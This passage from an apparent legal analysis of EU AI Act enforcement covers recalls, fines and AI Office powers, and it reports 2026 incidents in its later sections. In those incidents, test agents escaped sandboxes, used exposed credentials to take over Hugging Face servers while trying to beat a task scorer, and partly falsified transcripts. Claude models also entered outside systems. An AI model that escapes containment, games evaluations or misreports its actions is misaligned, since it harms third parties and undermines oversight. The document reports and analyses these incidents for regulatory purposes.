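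Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers systems that customers already have. Under the Act, a recall can mean returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the dispatch software runs on the company's own servers, the company can disable version 4.2 for everyone within minutes. If each ambulance service has installed its own copy, the company has to reach every service and check that it has stopped using that version.

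When a provider investigates a risk under Article 20, it must work with the deployer that reported the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the results of incident investigations. The complete report will normally contain the main findings, but an authority that wants the underlying tests should ask for them.

### When the authority orders a correction

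Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority pays particular attention to risks for vulnerable groups. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones.

The authority can collect its own evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues list its powers to carry out unannounced inspections, access documents and datasets, and acquire and reverse-engineer samples. It can access the source code of a high-risk system only when this is necessary to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

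If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law is stricter. The company has to correct the fault wherever in the EU it has supplied the system. If it does not, the authority must impose provisional measures on its own market and notify the Commission and the other Member States.

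Suppose the dispatch company had insisted that version 4.2 was safe and kept it running. The case could then have gone as follows:

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | The report arrives, and the authority notifies the Commission |
| 13 March | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures |
| 20 March | The authority finds a breach and orders a correction |
| 10 April | Latest possible deadline for the company |
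| 11 April | The authority bans version 4.2 provisionally in Portugal and notifies the other countries |
| 11 July | If nobody has objected, the ban counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the software too |
| 11 October | If someone has objected, the Commission must have decided whether the ban is justified |

For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the objection period is 30 days instead of three months.

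In this example, an EU-wide restriction takes at least four months from the first report. Other countries can act sooner, since each can evaluate the software and restrict it on its own market. The early alert therefore does more to prevent further harm than the later recognition of the ban, which mainly stops a company from selling in countries whose authorities have not acted.

### Dangerous systems that break no rule

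A high-risk system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. For example, dispatch software might be as accurate as the provider promised, but dispatchers might trust it so much that they stop listening for signs of distress. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority must then consult the relevant rights body and require measures to remove the risk. It immediately informs the Commission and the other Member States, and the Commission decides whether the measures are justified.

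Compliance with the law is good evidence that a system is safe, but not proof, because the requirements are general and technical standards can be out of date. A provider may therefore be ordered to make changes at its own expense, though it could object that it followed the law. Because it has broken no rule, it should face no fine unless it ignores the order.

A bigger problem is that Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. Suppose a companion chatbot with no high-risk use makes some of its users more depressed but breaches no provision of the Act. Under Article 79, the authority can evaluate the chatbot but can order a correction only if it finds a breach. The Act therefore gives the authority less power over this chatbot than over a compliant CV tool, which is high-risk. The EU's general product-safety law may fill the gap for consumer products.

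### Systems under the AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Articles 75a to 75d set out the main powers (official version on EUR-Lex).

The Office can ask for information in two ways. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, and an incomplete answer can then also lead to a fine. A simple request is quicker when a company is cooperating, but the Office should use a decision if it suspects the company will leave out unfavourable information.

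The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system and explain how it works. It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

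Orders to retain data are particularly useful because deployers may delete their logs after six months. However, if a developer sells a CV tool to an unrelated supermarket chain, the chain stays under national supervision. The Office can order the developer to keep its records but will probably need the national authority's help to preserve the chain's records.

During an investigation, the company can offer commitments, for example to retrain the tool and have an outside auditor test it every quarter. The Office can make these binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on false or incomplete information. Commitments can correct a fault much sooner than a contested decision, but they leave open whether the company broke the law, and a ruling on that would have helped a rejected applicant who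 wants to sue.

If the company doesn't offer acceptable commitments, the Office sends it preliminary findings, including the measures the Office is considering. If the Office then establishes a breach, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and describe what it has done to comply. It can also charge the company the full cost of its work on the breach. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty.

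### General-purpose models

For models, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. This can include the tests behind an incident report or internal records that the report left out. The provider's lawyers may supply the information, but the provider remains responsible if it is wrong.

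If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of Member State representatives.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work. Otherwise the provider could see which prompts the evaluators tried and train the model to pass those tests.

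Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider:

- to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

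The list omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, so the Commission cannot use the first item to request a missing report. It can still demand the facts under Article 91 and fine the provider for the breach. A recall is the most drastic measure but has the fewest written conditions, since it does not require a prior evaluation. In practice, the principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from requesting a recall when a better filter would be enough.

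A provider that refuses a "request" can be fined, so the word is misleading. As with AI systems, the provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

### What non-compliance can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, false or missing information, refused access, and failure to carry out a requested measure. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is

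0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million.

Article 99 sets the same maximum fine for most breaches involving AI systems. The maximum is 7% for prohibited practices, or €700 million for this company, and 1% for false information, or €100 million. The maximum fine for a false answer about a model is therefore three times the maximum for one about a system.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose systems it supervises, for example if they refuse an inspection or ignore an order to correct a fault. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover:

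€10 billion / 365 ≈ €27.4 million a day, and 5% of that is about €1.4 million.

The wording is clumsy because the limit refers to "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". If "average daily" applied only to income, the company could owe €500 million a day, which would be disproportionate.

At the maximum rate, daily penalties add up to a 3% fine after 219 days, whatever the company's size. They alone may not stop a very profitable product. If the system earns €3 million a day, the company still makes money while it refuses to comply. But the penalties make delay more expensive, and the Office can add a fine.

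For models, the Commission does not seem to have the power to impose periodic penalty payments. Article 101 mentions fixing their amount, and the implementing regulation sets limitation periods for them, but neither clearly grants that power. If a provider still refused a requested measure after a fine, the Commission would probably have to begin proceedings for a second fine.

| | High-risk system under a national authority | System under the AI Office | General-purpose model |
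|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an incident report | Appropriate measures within 7 days | The same, if the system is high-risk | At the Commission's discretion |
| Deadline for an ordered correction | At most 15 working days | A reasonable period | None in the Act |
| Fine for failing to report an incident | Depends on national law | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to 3% of turnover |
| Daily penalties | Depend on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No clear power |

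Fines for failing to report differ between Member States because Article 99(4) does not list Article 73 among the provisions with a 3% ceiling. The Omnibus closes this gap for the AI Office by letting it fine breaches of any applicable provision. Member States still set the penalty for systems under their own supervision, so a company that conceals a death could be fined much less in one country than in another.

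For AI systems, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers, so a developer with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### Speed and the right to be heard

A company needs time to answer an accusation, but a faulty system may keep harming people in the meantime. Article 18 of the general law on product checks, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to give reasons for a measure and normally to allow the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

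The ten working days for a hearing are longer than the seven days that Article 73(8) allows. An authority that wants to suspend a system after an incident report therefore has to rely on the exception for urgent cases or choose a measure that needs no hearing. It would be reasonable to treat most deaths as urgent while the fault may still be active. A report about past discrimination by a tool that the provider has already switched off is less urgent, so the authority can request documents in the first week instead.

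The dispatch software's errors are a strong reason not to wait. Version 4.2 rated 31 of 9,400 calls too low. If the centres that use it handle 3,000 calls a day in total, they would receive 42,000 calls in ten working days, or two weeks, and the software would underrate about 139 of them.

But a ban could be worse. Over the same two weeks, human dispatchers working without software would make 210 such errors if they underrate one call in 200, while version 4.1 would make 42 if it underrates one in 1,000. The best urgent measure is therefore to return to the older version, but the authority can learn this only by asking the company or its customers. Hearing the company, even by phone on the first day, would help protect callers as well as the company.

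The implementing regulation gives model providers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine them. Their response can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes. After receiving the findings, they can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence unredacted, but not the Commission's internal documents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, the rights in Article 18 also apply to model providers, with the necessary changes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

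These safeguards take time, so the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health.

A provider might challenge this power in court. The AI Act authorises the Commission to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and an urgent ban looks like more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to have a model restricted or withdrawn, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. That argument is plausible, but the regulation provides for an order where the Act provides for a request, so an explicit power in the Act would have been safer.

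Authorities can justify imposing a measure before a hearing if they can easily reverse it. Suspending a version for two weeks costs the company money, but the authority can lift the suspension if the company turns out to be right. Authorities can delay fines and permanent bans until the company has presented a full defence, since the suspension protects people in the meantime.

### Does the Commission have to respond to a model incident?

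Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act explicitly requires the authority to respond to a serious incident only if it involves a high-risk system. For models with systemic risk, the Commission can choose whether to intervene. The wording supports them, since authorities "shall take" measures under Article 73(8), while the Commission "may request" them under Article 93.

The contrast is hard to defend when the same office receives both reports. Suppose a developer sells a CV-screening tool built on its own model, and a fault in the model makes the tool reject women. The AI Office has seven days to take measures on the report about the tool but no deadline for the report about the model, even though the fault may affect hundreds of other products built on it.

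For high-risk systems, Article 73(8) requires an authority to deal with a report promptly but does not require it to order a correction. The "appropriate" measures it must take can be modest. Article 73(11) also requires authorities to notify the Commission of incidents "whether or not they have taken action". That phrase may only reflect that the notice comes first, but it is also consistent with some reports needing no further action.

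There are good reasons to give the Commission some discretion over models. Withdrawing one could shut down thousands of products that work well, including some in hospitals. Finding the cause inside a large model may take months, and the provider may already be working on a fix. These reasons support letting the Commission choose the measure, but they do not justify letting it leave a report unanswered.

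A duty to decide within a fixed time, and to give reasons, would preserve that choice. The AI Office already has a similar duty to reply within four months when a national authority asks it to look into a system. A duty to decide would also matter in court, because people who challenge an EU institution for doing nothing generally have to show that it was obliged to act.

### Too few investigators

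Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but they were spread across six units, including ones for robotics and "AI for Societal Good". The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 for the Act as a whole. METR, which focuses on a narrow range of risks, has about 30 staff.

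The 36-person unit that evaluates models could complete roughly 18 thorough investigations a year if it did nothing else, or nine if they took half its time. This assumes that each investigation takes as much effort as Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, to which Apollo assigned six people for four months (24 person-months). That would be enough for an ordinary year with 5 to 15 providers, but not for several urgent cases at once.

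Recruitment is difficult partly because of pay. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, senior technical staff at the Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000. The UK AI Security Institute, also a public body, pays $126,000 to $175,000, and leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices. Gardhouse and colleagues also found no clear plan for how the Office would get the computing power for large evaluations.

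The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but it must take into account any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which know the leading models well, now have agreements with the companies that make them. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between an experienced evaluator and a more independent one.

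### Companies and servers outside the EU

The Act applies to foreign providers that supply the EU market, but the AI Office can inspect only premises in the EU. If a developer keeps its model and engineers in California, officials can demand documents and remote access, but they cannot enter the building or seal the servers. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

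These powers work well against a company with large European sales, which has much to lose from a fine or a ban. But a small developer with no office, staff or bank account in the EU could ignore letters from the Commission, which would struggle to collect a fine.

If nothing else can remove a serious risk from an AI system, authorities can also require internet companies to restrict access to an online service. Gardhouse and colleagues read this power as covering the interfaces through which other software calls an AI system. Articles 91 to 94 contain no equivalent power for models. Blocking would keep most ordinary customers away, but a determined user could still reach a foreign website through a server in another country.

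### When a recall cannot work

A provider can switch off a model for every user if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them can continue to run the model offline. In that case, the provider can still remove the files from its own page, ask hosting sites to do the same, warn users and publish a corrected version. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 95% of them delete it after a warning, the other 5,000 can still run it and pass it on. Those 5,000 may include the people who wanted the dangerous version.

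A fine for failing to retrieve every copy would punish the provider for something it cannot do. The Omnibus takes this into account in its preamble on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how it was released, including as open source. The same approach would make sense for recalls in general. The provider of an open model also has to find serious faults before release, because correction afterwards will be incomplete.

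Agents pose a similar difficulty even when their provider controls the servers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that returning an agent to an earlier state requires that state to be safe, and that no safe state may exist once the agent has taken irreversible actions. If an agent has sent 10,000 customers' bank details to a stranger, disabling it prevents further leaks but does not recover the data. An order to correct the fault should therefore also cover its effects, for example by requiring the provider to warn those customers.

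Authorities can still limit the harm from published weights by acting against the companies that use them. If a recruitment firm builds a CV tool on a copy of the faulty model, the firm is the tool's provider and must correct or withdraw it under Article 20. The national authority can enforce this duty even if the model's developer has done all it can. To find such firms, the authority needs to know which model each product runs on, and it can demand that information from the product's provider.

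## The 2026 cases of AI agents entering outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies during tests. Neither developer intended its agents to reach real organisations. These cases are the first serious test of the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models. They also raise the question of whether the duty applies to incidents during testing, which the invented examples did not.

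### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that could not find a solution looked for ways to cheat.

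The first signs came two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 26 May an agent used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent behaving this way in late May. But when the server failed on 4 July under the load of agent activity, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board on it or understand what the communication meant. The security team closed some gaps and rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the messages. The cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

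On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed publicly. A day later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had extensive control over several groups of servers. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own agents.

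OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after those first commands, and only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network. Investigators found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

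### What METR found

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the codes that proved a task was complete, but they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how codes were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

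About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were partly false because an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples were small, and the investigators did not see agents rewrite the original transcripts. Even small false entries are a concern for incident reporting, because providers rely on these records to work out what happened.

The independent investigation covered mostly 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier warning signs, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that it had noted any redactions important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

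### Claude models in outside systems

Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular, an outside company that helped test Anthropic's models, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding". Neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed the break-ins until that week. Anthropic notified the companies and Irregular on 27 July. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records after OpenAI's disclosure.

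Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned in its September assessment, which includes the fourth break-in. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them, while the Claude models had an open connection that nobody had checked. OpenAI soon disclosed a case of the second kind too. In early August, Reuters reported that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet.

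### What the AI Office learned, and when

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally" before the public knew, according to Foo (2026). OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission of the link within about a day.

A briefing is not a formal incident report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed a formal report about the Hugging Face incident, but the filing date does not seem to be public. If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fell on 25 July. The Commission does not seem to have said whether Anthropic filed a formal report.

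Two other OpenAI incidents came to light in September. One was the takeover of the German wiki in the spring, and the other involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages.

| Event | Company knew by | Contact with the Commission | Formal report | Public disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | Before OpenAI's disclosure | Yes; date not public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
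| First three Claude break-ins | 27 July | Before Anthropic's disclosure | Not publicly confirmed | 30 July by Anthropic |
| German wiki | Weeks before its September statement | By 7 September | Probably; accounts conflict | 4 September by researchers |
| RubyGems | Not public | By 18 September | No | 11 September by researchers |

News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* (2026) cited a Commission spokesperson as confirming the report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. In the version carried by The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), the spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had "indeed received an incident report" but did not name the incident in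 that sentence. Reuters' account is more likely to be right because Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, though he could have meant the report about Hugging Face.

### The missing report on RubyGems

Independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. They said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

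The missing report does not prove a breach of the AI Act. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company had nothing to report. If the researchers are correct but the attempt failed, the event was probably a near miss and not reportable. OpenAI may be interpreting the duty rather narrowly, as Euractiv suggests, but on these facts even a broader interpretation might not have required a report.

A more practical problem is how a company sorts such events internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, while Hugging Face went through its usual process for security incidents. Unlike security teams, researchers who study odd model behaviour may not be used to legal deadlines and could easily miss one. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment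 and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after their AI agents enter outside systems. The Commission can verify those choices only by asking for records.

### When the Commission asked for information

Sources date the Commission's requests to both August and October. Mätzler's account for model providers dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them on 29 August. The page's summary gives that as the date the Commission sent them, but the article gives it only as the date of her confirmation. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers.

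The October date comes from later coverage. On 17 October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two companies had received their requests in October.

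There may have been two rounds of requests. Virkkunen described the first requests as covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The requests that Stanciuc describes asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. These questions would make sense as a follow-up to the first answers. But Constantin does not say when the requests were sent, and October may only be when journalists learned of them. The August round is well supported. A second round in October is plausible, but no public document seems to confirm it.

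On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, it had not announced an investigation.

The Commission's enforcement powers over models began on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their first incidents. EU law generally does not allow retroactive penalties, so a fine based only on events in July could be challenged. The Commission would have a stronger case for penalizing a failure that continued into August or a misleading answer to its requests.

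### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The think tank cep considers the Hugging Face case exempt because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and the model mainly responsible was unreleased. On this view, the AI Office has no clear channel to receive a report on what cep calls the most consequential AI security incident so far.

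MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how the exception for real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained environment. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI was not running such a trial on Hugging Face's servers, so a literal reading favours the companies.

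The purpose of the exemption supports the opposite reading. Legislators can exempt laboratory work because it normally affects nobody outside the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once an agent controls another company's servers. Oddly, the literal reading also requires a developer to report a serious incident if it openly tests a hiring tool on consenting applicants, but not if its agent accidentally breaks into other companies' systems during a test. EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly, which would help the Commission, but the definition of real-world testing is a serious obstacle.

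Under a possible middle reading, the exemption covers the evaluation only until the agents left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would then have had no duty under the Act to report the message board in May, but it might have had one after 11 July. This reading fits the purpose of the exemption fairly well, although the wording does not expressly divide a single test in two.

### The unreleased model

A second obstacle would remain even without the research exemption. As cep and Huxiu both point out, Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, and OpenAI never sold or released the prototype that led the attack.

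The companies' position is harder to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, says Sol is a released product available in Europe, so its provider has to report serious incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Some of the harm came from this small share. According to OpenAI, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

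Under the Code, what matters is whether a signatory's model was involved, even if it was not the main cause. OpenAI could argue that the tested version of Sol lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the product is safer than the test suggested, but a weaker argument against reporting, because Article 55 applies to the model, and ChatGPT is only one of the systems built on it.

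Without Sol, the case for a reporting duty would be much weaker. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If all 1,200 agents had run on the prototype, Hugging Face would have suffered the same kind of attack, but OpenAI could have argued that no model covered by Article 55 was involved. This problem is likely to recur, since developers often run their most demanding tests on unreleased models.

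Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Two official texts offer some support. The Act's preamble excludes a provider's own model used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Internal use that leads to an attack exposing personal data could fail the second condition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later development from the same main pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If the prototype and a released model came from the same run, the Commission could treat them as one model. OpenAI has said only that the prototype is comparable in scale to Sol.

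### Whether the harm was serious enough

If the Act covers the event, the harm must still qualify as a serious incident under Article 3(49). Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure appears to have failed. Stealing personal data could breach laws protecting fundamental rights, but OpenAI describes the private data as limited, and the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems requires interference with those rights to be large-scale.

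The break-in fits much better under serious cybersecurity breaches, the extra category in the Code and the Commission's guidelines. Agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, which is hard to describe as anything but a serious breach. OpenAI signed the Code, so it had good reason to report the break-in.

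The Claude cases are harder to assess because less is publicly known about the damage. Unauthorised access is a security breach, but not every breach is serious. That may be one reason the Commission asked for more details. If a victim were in the EU, it would also be easier to show that the risk had effects there, although Article 55 does not expressly limit reports to harm within the EU.

The wiki incident is the one with the weakest grounds for a report. However, Hennis notes that a provider monitoring public forums, as the Code suggests, might have found its agents' posts without help from outside researchers.

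### Risk assessment as a separate breach

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The Commission may not need to prove that anyone missed a report, because a breach of that duty would not depend on the definition of a serious incident or on a reporting deadline.

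The Commission's best argument rests on the word "development", because development mostly takes place before release. The companies can reply that Article 2(8) exempts the whole activity from the Act, including this duty. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read them as requiring a company with a systemic-risk model on the market to also manage the risks of developing that model further. This reading would cover tests of Sol, but it would cover the prototype only if the Commission could show that the prototype and Sol were legally the same model.

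OpenAI's own account contains much of the evidence for such a case. OpenAI did not run its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning on the ExploitGym tests, and it did not apply all of its product safeguards to them. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That last claim needs some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so the July version might have done worse. In cep's view, recognising misconduct in one transcript is also much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of them. Still, a provider can show that it took a risk seriously without a perfect monitor. Running no such monitor on a test designed to find dangerous abilities is harder to justify than running an imperfect one.

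### How OpenAI changed its tests

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August.

The company now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. It is also introducing more isolated sandboxes and stricter limits on internet access. New rules specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

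This last rule addresses the failure in May and July more directly than a stronger sandbox would. An internal team had seen the warning signs, but the people deciding whether to resume the tests did not understand them. With a day's warning, 30 minutes would have left ample time to stop the agents. But the rule works only if the monitor classifies the alert as severe and staff are willing to interrupt an expensive test for what may be a false alarm. METR's investigation did not cover these remedies, so its findings are not independent evidence that they work.

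### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, so it does not depend on the outcome of the EU's dispute over unreleased models and reportable harm.

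A claim based only on failure to disclose would probably have been harder to bring. In its September coverage of the wiki, Fortune (2026) found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53 does require reports of some critical safety incidents, but its categories are narrow.

Both sides can draw on OpenAI's published account. The state can point to the agents' unauthorised communication in May, the internet access that staff observed that month and the decision to resume testing in July. The employees' emails about poor monitoring may also help the state. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. But a company does not need to know which flaw agents will use to foresee that they might escape, especially if earlier agents have already escaped.

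## Choices in designing a reporting duty

California's SB 53 covers models that a company has trained but never released, if the training used enough computing power. That would have avoided one of the disputes over OpenAI's prototype. But the law requires a report only after a few kinds of severe event, so OpenAI might still not have had to file one. Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. They studied nine American industries, including aviation, rail, medicine and nuclear power, but did not calculate whether reporting is worth its cost.

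### Reporting laws outside the EU

Three US states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models. China's rule is older and concerns illegal content.

| Law | Who must report | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
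| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Developers covered by the Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning of it | State emergency agency and attorney general |
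| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content | No fixed number of hours or days | Government authorities |

In all three states, a developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

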